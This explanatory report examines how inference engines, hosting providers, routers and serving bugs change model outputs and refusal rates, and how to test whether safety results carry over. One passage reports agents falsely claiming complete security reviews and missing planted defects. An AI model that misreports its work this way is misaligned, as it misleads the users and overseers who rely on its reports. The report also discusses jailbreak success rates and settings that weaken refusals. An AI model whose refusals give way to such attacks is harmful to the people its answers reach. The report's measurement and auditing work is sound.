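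A rate of 39 to 55% is weak evidence of how many responses would become unsafe, because a model can reword a refusal and still refuse. None of these math experiments measured refusals.

However, rounding differences can also change refusals. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 472 harmful requests to the same models in a shuffled order, which changes how the engine groups requests and therefore how it rounds. Each request included an instruction not to refuse. For one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two runs disagreed on 36 requests, of which 17 got a harmful response only in one run and 19 only in the other. The attack success rate differed by only 0.4 percentage points between the runs, although they disagreed on 7.6% of requests.

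Across 84 such comparisons of seven models, the attack success rate never changed by more than 2.75 points. These rounding differences therefore had little effect on the overall rate, but a model can still refuse a particular request in one run and comply with it in the next.

### Attack success on different engines

Pape and colleagues ran one safety test on two of their five models, using JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests. The table compares the attack success rates with accuracy on the math problems.

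| Software | DeepSeek distilled: math accuracy | DeepSeek distilled: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: math accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 48.9% | 84.23% | 2.0% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 48.2% | 84.15% | 2.0% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 47.1% | 84.23% | 2.0% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 51.8% | 83.85% | 2.0% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 47.3% | 84.53% | 2.0% |
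| Ollama | 61.87% | 42.9% | 74.30% | 2.0% |

The distilled model's attack success rate ranged from 42.9% on Ollama to 51.8% on vLLM. A developer who tested it on Ollama and then deployed it on vLLM would have underestimated the risk. But the model complied with more than 40% of the requests on every engine, so it wasn't safe on any of them.

Llama's rate was 2.0% on every engine, even though Ollama lowered its math accuracy by about 10 points. This is good evidence that an engine can damage one ability without noticeably affecting refusals. It is weaker evidence that Llama's refusals don't depend on the engine at all, because requests that are easy to refuse can't reveal small differences. An attack that succeeded half the time might reveal some.

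The researchers looked for causes only in the math and science tests, so nobody has shown that preprocessing causes the safety gap. The table contains some evidence against that explanation. SGLang and vLLM had neither the extra token nor the penalty, yet their attack success rates differed by 4.7 points, more than half of the total gap. LMDeploy's rate was almost the same as SGLang's, although LMDeploy added the extra token to this model's prompts in the math and science tests. Ollama's low rate could be due to the token, the penalty, rounding or a combination.

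Ollama's low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused more often. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it may have counted muddled or incomplete answers as failures. The distilled model's answers to the science questions were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with the reference, so the engine changed how the model writes.

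The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate more than the choice of engine. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data. The average attack success rate was 96.0% with a judge that searched for keywords and 2.7% with an AI judge that followed more detailed scoring instructions. Pape and colleagues used the same judge for every engine, so differences between judges don't explain their 8.9-point gap, but the gap could be larger or smaller with another judge.

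The number of requests also limits what can be concluded from the gap. Repeated runs on one engine varied by only about one point, so the gap is not just variation between runs. But the strength of the evidence that it would appear with other harmful requests depends on how many outcomes changed in each direction, which can't be determined from the averages. If nine requests succeeded only with vLLM and none only with Ollama, chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. If 19 succeeded only with vLLM and 10 only with Ollama, the gap would be the same, but chance would produce one at least that large about 14% of the time.

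### A speed setting that weakened refusals

Potraghloo and colleagues provide stronger evidence that engine settings can affect safety. They tested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Operators can make such a model faster by using even fewer experts per token, which takes a one-line configuration change in vLLM and llama.cpp.

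The researchers used about two thirds of the usual number of experts, as an earlier study had recommended. They sent the same 472 harmful requests with the instruction not to refuse. The attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE, and by 9.5 points for OLMoE and 6.6 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than 2 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

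The increase for Qwen1.5-MoE was much larger than the 2.75 points that shuffling the requests could produce, and human judges confirmed most of it. But the effect depended on the model and the request. Two of the other four models in the main comparison became safer, and two did not change significantly. Without the instruction not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate did not change at all.

Using fewer experts changes the model's calculations but not its input, so this is not a preprocessing effect, but it helps explain which text differences matter for safety. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE responses that became harmful, 92 differed from the original response at the first token. Responses that stayed safe or stayed harmful tended to diverge later, after the model had begun to refuse or comply. In Verma's comparison of attention backends, the texts typically first differed around the 224th character. If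 refusals follow the same pattern, many of the differences between backends would come too late to turn a refusal into compliance.

The timing also suggests a remedy. Potraghloo and colleagues used all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of each response, then fewer for the rest. For the three affected models, this brought the attack success rate to within 1.3 points of its original level and kept at least 85% of the speedup. It worked less well against prompts that dictate the first words of the response or place the harmful task later.

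### How rarely papers name the engine

Readers often can't tell which engine produced a published result. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and identified 9,018 whose authors ran open language models. Of these, 2,257 did not link to any code, and only 820 of those 2,257 (36%) named the engine.

Papers with code are not always more informative. The researchers examined 6,098 links to GitHub, the most common place to publish code. Of these, 460 led to pages that were empty, deleted or without any code, and another 1,778 led to code without a list of the software it needs. The remaining 3,860, or 63%, led to code with such a list, but the list may not specify exact versions. These figures are approximate because an AI model did most of the classification. When it looked for the engine's name in a sample of 50 papers, its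 results matched the researchers' for 94% of them. The figures also cover AI research in general, not safety tests specifically.

The engine's name alone may not identify the settings a model ran with. Ollama's current documentation gives a default repetition penalty of 1.0, which turns the penalty off. The version that Pape and colleagues tested used 1.1, which lowered the distilled model's math score by more than 11 points. If a paper names Ollama but gives neither the version nor the penalty, readers can't tell whether the penalty was on.

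## Hosted models that differ from the tested model

Many people who use a large open model send requests to a company that hosts it rather than running it themselves. The company picks the engine, and Pape and colleagues found that an engine's defaults alone can change a model's answers. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 hosted Llama models gave measurably different outputs from the weights Meta had released. Some model developers now test such hosts from the outside.

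### Why Moonshot tests other companies' services

The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. After it released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores for the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these scores to wrong decoding settings. Decoding settings control how software picks each token from the probabilities the model produces.

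One of these settings is the temperature T. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the software picks the first one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% of the time at 0.5, and 73% of the time at 2. A second setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen total probability. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when K2 Thinking reasons. It also checks that customers send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request.

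Wrong settings did not explain everything. On a test called LiveBenchmark, Moonshot saw a "stark contrast" between its own service and a third party's, and tests of more hosts showed that such differences were widespread. The company then released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its Kimi K2.6 model. It consists of six checks:

| Check | What it tests | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings | Wrong temperature or top-p |
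| OCRBench | Reading text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Wrong image preprocessing |
| AIME 2025 | Competition math with very long solutions | Errors in the engine's stored calculations, damage from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | Using software tools at the right time and in the right format | Tool errors, which add up over an agent's task |
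| SWE-Bench | Programming as an agent | Faults that appear only in a complete agent task |

A host has to pass pre-verification before the other checks begin. OCRBench takes about five minutes, while the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Other hosts can use the scores from Moonshot's own service as a target, which were 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME.

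MMMU Pro can probably detect serious preprocessing mistakes, since shrinking the images clearly lowered GPT-5.5's score in Pola's test. Quantization could also lower the score, so a low score does not prove that preprocessing is the cause. But if a host scores badly on MMMU Pro and normally on AIME, which has no images, its image handling is the first thing to check.

None of the six checks measures refusals or any other safety behavior, so a host's model could pass them all and still comply with more harmful requests than Moonshot's does. This is realistic because using fewer experts weakened Qwen1.5-MoE's refusals but had little effect on its general knowledge.

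### Tool calls on other hosts

Moonshot has published results for an earlier version, the K2 Vendor Verifier, which focused on tool calls. A tool call is a model's request, in a fixed format, for an application to do something, such as search the web. The check sends the same conversations to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. The testing program EvalScope also offers this check.

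Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from November 15, 2025 list 1,958 tool calls for K2 Thinking on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its Turbo service and 1,703 on Fireworks, an outside host. Every call had the right format, but K2 Thinking made 13% fewer calls on Fireworks than on the standard service.

Since two hosts can make the same number of calls in different conversations, the verifier also calculates a similarity score:

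F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of conversations in which both services call a tool, b the number in which only the outside host does, and c the number in which only Moonshot does. A host that made 1,958 calls, as Moonshot did, could reach the published minimum of 73% by agreeing with Moonshot on 1,429 of them. The two services would then disagree on 1,058 of the test's 4,000 conversations (26%). The standard is presumably this lenient because random sampling at a temperature of 1.0 makes even one service's results vary between runs.

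vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a much larger gap to its causes. An engineer ran the tool-call test on an earlier Kimi K2 model using vLLM. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and vLLM produced 218.

Most of the failures came from the chat template. Kimi's template opens the assistant's turn only if software passes it an option to do so. The template did not declare this option by name, and vLLM drops undeclared options for security reasons, so the prompt ended right after the user's message. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list containing an empty piece of text, and the template printed the code for that list into the prompt.

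Another fault was in how vLLM processed the model's output. Kimi normally labels its tool calls in a form like "functions.search:2", and vLLM discarded valid calls with a shorter label like "search:2". The model tends to write the short form when similar labels appear earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old labels before passing the conversation to the model. The released weights don't include this preprocessing step, so a host has to know about it and add it.

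After the repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid tool calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007) and about 320 invalid ones. In some of the invalid calls, the model called a tool that the application had not offered in that request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model can choose. The lack of an Enforcer in vLLM could matter for safety, because an application may withdraw an agent's permission to do something by removing the tool from the list it offers. The test caught calls to missing tools as errors, but a carelessly written application might carry them out.

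### One model name, many hosts

Routing services such as OpenRouter forward a request for a model to one of several companies, often depending on price and availability, so a customer may not know which host answered. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts on AI Ping, the routing service where they work. Of these, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The hosts differed in speed, maximum input length and how they reported errors, but the study did not compare the quality of their answers. Routing can save customers money, and in one comparison it cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8%.

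He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, did. They used a router but fixed the host for each request, so that they could compare hosts of the same model. The largest differences were for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Hosts | Questions per host | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 11 | 150 | 56% | 96% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 150 | 78% | 84% |
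| Programming (HumanEval) | 9 | 100 | 63% | 84% |

Cloudflare had the lowest score on all three tests. It charged about six times as much as the cheapest host, which scored 96% in math. Someone who tested Cloudflare's version only on knowledge questions would have found little wrong with it.

This was an extreme case. For four of the other five models, the best and worst hosts were within two points of each other in math. He and colleagues did not identify the cause of the large gap, which could be quantization, a serving bug, decoding settings or the router itself. Testers can also create such a gap by accident. In an early run, the researchers' limit on answer length cut off solutions and made a strong model look badly damaged until they corrected it.

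Routing also complicates the meaning of a safety score. If a router sends a share wᵢ of requests to host i, and that host's rate of unsafe outcomes is Rᵢ, users experience an overall rate of

R = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests on one host, which gets 90% of the traffic, and 20% on another, which gets the remaining 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 38 succeed, 20 of them through the smaller host, so the overall rate is 3.8%. A developer who tested only the larger host would report 2%. The overall rate can also rise without any change in either host if the larger one has an outage and the router moves its traffic to the smaller one.

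Such moves are common enough to matter. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest host that met their standards changed in 4 of 17 cases over the first interval and 2 of 18 over the second. Most of these changes involved availability, and one followed a drop in quality.

Even a fixed route can vary between requests, so one good run is weak evidence about the route. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran 20 long tests on each of seven routes and found that the worst runs differed more from the reference model on some routes than on others.

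He and colleagues propose a router that tests each host separately for each kind of task before sending it any users, and otherwise uses a trusted host. In a 36-hour trial with 12 hosts, it moved traffic to a host that cost 80% less, and 88.3% of the answers were correct. Good results on knowledge questions did not guarantee good results even in math, which suggests that refusals would need their own test.

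### Three faults in Anthropic's own service

Even when a developer hosts its own model and controls the whole serving stack, users may get something other than the tested model. Sometimes this is deliberate. In the coding-agent tests in *Permission Denied* (2026), a fallback model answered 29.9% of requests made to Claude Fable 5. It can also be accidental, as it was at Anthropic in August and September 2025.

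Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. In September, Anthropic published a postmortem that identified three separate faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 |
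| Server misconfiguration | Errors during token generation corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1 (August 25–28), Sonnet 4 (August 25–September 2) |
| Compiler bug | The step that finds the highest-scoring next tokens malfunctioned | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The routing error involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. It is probably the fault dated August 5 to September 4 in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). According to the log, that fault affected a small percentage of requests at first and grew worse from August 29. The misconfiguration had more visible symptoms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some answers contained odd characters or broken code.

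These were routing and generation faults, not preprocessing faults. A correctly prepared request could still reach the wrong server or produce damaged output. But they show that tests of a model can miss faults in the service that runs it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, likely for several reasons. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and both the misconfiguration and the compiler bug affected Google's TPUs, so a test on Nvidia or Amazon chips would not have detected either. The faults also had different symptoms and affected different shares of requests, which made user reports hard to interpret.

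Averages also hide rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of requests and lowers accuracy on those by 20 points, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points, which most evaluations can't detect. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the score would fall by 3.2 points, but only a test run during that hour would show the drop.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His objection is fair for the compiler bug, because finding the highest-scoring tokens has an exact answer. Comparing the code's result with that answer is a more direct test than watching for a decline in the model's writing.

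### What Claude Code sent to the model

Anthropic had another series of complaints in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Effect on requests |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4–April 7 | Same text, different setting |
| Removal of old reasoning from resumed sessions | March 26–April 10 | Part of the conversation history missing |
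| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16–20 | Additional instructions |

Anthropic chose the lower effort because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It knew from its tests that results would be slightly worse and waits much shorter, but users preferred the better results. The two other changes altered the text that reached the model, so they resemble the template faults in Kimi K2 more than the server faults of 2025.

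To save money, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn and left only the latest block. Claude continued to edit files and run tools, but with less and less record of why it had started. Users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. An evaluation that starts every task in a new session and runs it without a break would never trigger the bug.

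The system prompt instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested this instruction for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

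A 3% drop on one of several evaluations is modest evidence of harm, especially without a margin of error. It is better evidence that test results depend on which evaluations are run, since the change had passed the original evaluations before a different set flagged it.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have missed all the problems Claude Code users had with the same model. Anthropic's staff could miss them too, because many were using internal versions of Claude Code. The company now wants more staff to use the exact public version, and it plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

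### Unchanged safety or no test?

No published finding shows that Claude became less safe during either Anthropic incident. The available accounts suggest that nobody measured refusals during the faults, rather than that someone measured them and found no change. Anthropic's April post covers coding quality, speed and usage limits but not refusals, and the 2025 incident log mentions only degraded output. The Kimi verifiers and the comparison of hosts by He and colleagues did not test refusals either.

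Some of these cases could plausibly affect safety. A fault in choosing tokens could turn a refusal into compliance, especially if it changed the first word of an answer. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning might forget why it decided to leave a file alone. A 100-word limit leaves less room to tell the user what the agent did not check. But these are guesses, and a fault that garbles the output could just as well make harmful answers useless.

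Two studies did compare safety-related behavior between services. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review large collections of files, including program code with planted security defects. They then checked whether agents that skipped files admitted it. They ran two open models through OpenRouter, each on two fixed hosts, with the same agent software:

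| Model | Host | False claims of a complete review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Baidu | 23 of 50 runs | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Novita | 19 of 50 runs | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 25 of 50 runs | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Novita | 17 of 50 runs | 38% |

With 50 runs per host, the differences in false claims could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's 19-point gap in missed defects, since there were about 150 opportunities to find a defect on each host, though one poor run can miss several. A security review gives noticeably less protection if it misses 61% of the defects instead of 42%. The study did not look for the cause, which could be the hosts' preprocessing, their engines or the precision of the weights.

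In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly tested refusals on unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini but don't document where the answers come from. They found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three. An AI judge scored the answers to disguised harmful requests, giving higher scores to more harmful answers.

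The differences went in both directions. In one test of Gemini-2.5-flash, Google's official service scored 0.90 and the resellers about 0.67. In a test of GPT-5-mini, one reseller scored 0.04 and the official service 0.02, a difference too small to mean much. The resellers' version of Gemini may have scored lower because it was too weak to give useful harmful answers, rather than because it was better at refusing. It answered only 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service.

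In 11 of 24 cases, the reseller's model failed an identity test, and some answers looked like those of a cheaper model. A researcher who measures safety through such a reseller may therefore be testing the wrong model, which is a more basic problem than different preprocessing. The study excluded routers that disclose their hosts, such as OpenRouter, so it provides little evidence about them.

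## Testing whether a safety result carries over

Moonshot's checks of outside hosts don't measure refusals, so anyone who reads a model's published refusal rate and then uses a different host has to assume that the rate still applies. That assumption rests on an argument:

1. With the tested pipeline, the model's rate of unsafe outcomes was acceptably low.
2. The live pipeline gives the model the same inputs, or the model's safety doesn't depend on the differences.
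3. The weights, inference engine, decoding settings and postprocessing are also the same, or differ harmlessly.
4. So the rate is acceptably low in live use too, for requests like those in the test.

It is easy to forget about the engine and its settings. Ollama's repetition penalty, for example, changed answers without changing any input.

The failure rate measured in a test is uncertain, even if the test found no failures. If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − r)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, so 1,000 trials without a failure rule out higher rates with 95% confidence but still allow a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 similar requests would give about 300 unsafe answers.

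The bound is weaker if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 50 requests, each worded in 20 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request. The test then amounts to only 50 trials, and zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

### Comparing the inputs

The easiest check is to compare the numbers that the two pipelines produce for a fixed set of files and messages, without running the model. Token IDs should match exactly. Pixel and audio values may differ slightly, so it helps to record the largest difference.

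Preprocessing code usually gives the same result every time, so a single example can reveal a fault, but some faults appear only under particular conditions. Mistral's faulty tokenizer file split "The" wrongly after an apostrophe, vLLM garbled empty messages to Kimi, and Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning only in sessions resumed after an hour. A thousand ordinary questions in English could miss all three faults. A good test set therefore includes unusual inputs, such as accented text in both encodings, a photo taken with the phone on its side, an animated image and a long conversation with tool calls.

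Customers of a hosted model can often see how many input tokens the service counted. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used this count to exclude services that turned a single letter into more than 10 tokens. If the count for a fixed message changes, the preprocessing has probably changed. An unchanged count is much weaker evidence that the preprocessing is the same, since different token sequences can have the same length.

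### Sending the same prompts through both pipelines

If the inputs differ, or nobody can inspect them, the next step is to send the same safety prompts through both pipelines and compare the outcomes prompt by prompt. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests give these results:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Safe with both pipelines | 974 |
| Unsafe with both | 10 |
| Unsafe only with the live pipeline | 12 |
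| Unsafe only with the tested pipeline | 4 |

The attack success rate is 1.4% with the tested pipeline and 2.2% with the live one, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the 16 requests whose outcome changed. If the pipelines were equally safe on average, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

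p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.08

where the numbers in parentheses count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 16 tosses. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the test has not shown that the live pipeline is less safe.

It hasn't shown that the pipelines are equally safe either. With n requests, of which b are unsafe only with the tested pipeline and c only with the live one, an approximate 90% confidence interval for the difference is

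(c − b)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

Here the range is about 0.1 to 1.5 points. The live rate could be almost the same as the tested rate or about twice as high, and the best estimate is that it rose by more than half. Reporting only "no significant difference" would leave out both the range and the estimate.

Pairing, which means running the same requests through both pipelines, makes the test more precise. If the tester had used two separate sets of 1,000 requests and found 14 and 22 unsafe answers, the interval for the difference would run from −0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The tester should also run the tested pipeline twice to measure how much its answers change at random.

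### How small a difference is small enough?

To show that two pipelines are equally safe for practical purposes, a tester first chooses the largest acceptable difference between them, called the equivalence margin. The usual method then tests two hypotheses, one that the difference is above the margin and the other that it is below the negative of the margin. The pipelines count as equivalent if both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

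In the example, the pipelines are equivalent with a margin of two percentage points but not with a margin of one. Two points would be generous, because it would allow the attack success rate to rise from 1.4% to 3.4%.

Smaller margins need many more prompts. If two pipelines have the same average rate and disagree on a share D of requests, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin δ is roughly

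n ≈ 8.6 × D/δ²

With the example's disagreement rate of 1.6%, a test needs about 1,400 prompts for a margin of one percentage point and about 34,000 for a margin of 0.2 points. Pipelines that rarely disagree need fewer prompts, which is another reason to fix known input differences first.

Testers should choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the results meet. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models, used a margin of seven points that a reviewer suggested after the results were in, and labeled the analysis exploratory for that reason. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin the data support. For the 1,000 requests above, that would be about 1.5 points, and readers could decide whether that is small enough.

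A difference can also be real and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles. For four models, McNemar's test found a difference, but it was at most 4.8 points, well within the study's 10-point margin. That margin may suit puzzles, but it would be far too wide for most tests of dangerous requests.

Averages across models need care. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that manages a model's calls and tools. The study scored 60,112 responses for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, meaning a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant but within the two-point margin the study had set in advance.

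The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task among several model calls and combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, probably in part because the software left the answer options out of most of the calls when it split up a multiple-choice question. This is close to a preprocessing fault, since those calls received an open-ended question instead.

The average also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change for these two models alone would be one point, which is within the margin, even though both models' scores changed by far more than the margin. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

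### Batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether refusals are affected by the other requests that an inference engine processes in the same batch. It found no overall effect across 14,250 records.

Kadadekar reports this null result in a way that other studies could follow. Kadadekar gives the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, 4.7 percentage points, and says smaller effects are still possible. The paper also reports a warning sign separately from the average. Of the 31 outcomes that changed, 28 became unsafe, far more than an even split would produce. But 31 cases are few, and Kadadekar does not consider them a good enough reason to change how services group requests.

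The paper also reports that server logs confirmed shared batches for only 22.1% of the requests. If none of the other requests shared a batch, averaging over all requests would dilute any effect of sharing one by a factor of 4.5. An overall sensitivity of 4.7 points would then correspond to an effect of about 21 points among the requests that did share a batch. This makes the null result much weaker than the 4.7-point figure suggests.

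Three related experiments show how much a first result can change under closer examination:

- With three small models, automatic scoring found that batching changed the outcome for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 of the changed cases by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine. Many of the rest were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.
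- Across 15 models, safety outcomes were no more likely to change than ordinary ones. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% depending on the model, and more changes went from compliance to refusal (159) than the other way (81).
- Rerunning 55 of the suspicious cases on standard vLLM changed 22 outcomes. With a vLLM setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, none changed.

The last experiment is strong evidence that rounding caused these particular changes. But it used one version of vLLM on one type of chip, with models of at most 3 billion parameters, and a single person did the manual review. The correction from 0.51% to 0.16% also matters for paired tests in general, because a judge that misclassifies a reworded refusal as compliance can produce false differences between pipelines.

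### Testing a live service from outside

A paired test shows how a service behaves on the day of the test, but the host may change the service the next week. Several research groups have therefore developed tests that a customer can repeat cheaply. These tests compare the service's current answers with reference answers, taken either from the original weights or from the same service at an earlier date.

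Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) carried out the audit that found 11 of 31 hosted Llama models different from Meta's weights. Their method, described in *Model Equality Testing*, collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and counts how many positions in two answers have the same token. The distance between the sources is

average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

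Suppose two reference answers match in 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match in only 15. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. To see whether chance could produce a distance this large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

Using 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking at a median rate of 77.4%, but it was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. Some hosts' answers differed from the reference answers as much as a completely different model's did.

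*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that, for smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, which is about the false alarm rate such tests normally allow. It also found large distances between copies of the same model and attributed these "false test results" to differences between inference frameworks. These are false alarms for a customer who suspects the host of substituting a cheaper model, but a different inference framework is a legitimate reason for an alarm when the question is whether a safety result carries over.

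A dishonest host could recognize unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is designed to reduce this risk. According to *DiFR* (2025), it takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks how highly the local copy ranks the service's tokens. If the service is running the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. *DiFR* uses a shared random seed so the tester can compare the service's tokens with those the reference model would produce.

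The newest tests are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the service reports for the first token of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The method detected changes as small as one additional training step, but only 23% of the services on OpenRouter reported the probabilities it needs.

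The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months. They found 9 likely changes across 14 services at Fireworks, or about 2.2 per service per year, and 11 across 71 services at Chutes, or about 0.8 per year. At the Fireworks rate, a service would change, on average, less than six months after a safety test. The method can't show whether a change affected the weights, the software or the hardware, or whether it made the model less safe.

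The 2026 method from the same group doesn't need the service to report token probabilities. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that even at a temperature of zero the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. After a tiny change to the model, the service usually returns the same token every time. If the tie is exact, three samples from an unchanged model will match by chance 25% of the time, so the method uses five such prompts. The chance that an unchanged model's samples match on all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

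In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, this method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five questions that ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colors. Models pick some options more often than others, so the frequencies act as a fingerprint. The tester asks each question 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. Each comparison gives a p-value, and the method combines the five so that a strong difference on one question still counts. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

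An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis, and the tests were correct more than 99.5% of the time. But they could reject a service that ran the correct model with a different system prompt or decoding settings. Miao and colleagues note that the method can't distinguish a substituted model from other changes in the serving stack.

All these tests can detect a change, but passing one is weak evidence that preprocessing is the same. A one-letter message will not reveal a new image size limit, a tokenizer fault that affects accented text or a template error that occurs only after a tool call. The tests also don't measure refusals, so when one fails, the tester still has to rerun the safety prompts to find out whether the change affects safety.

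### What rules and guidance ask for

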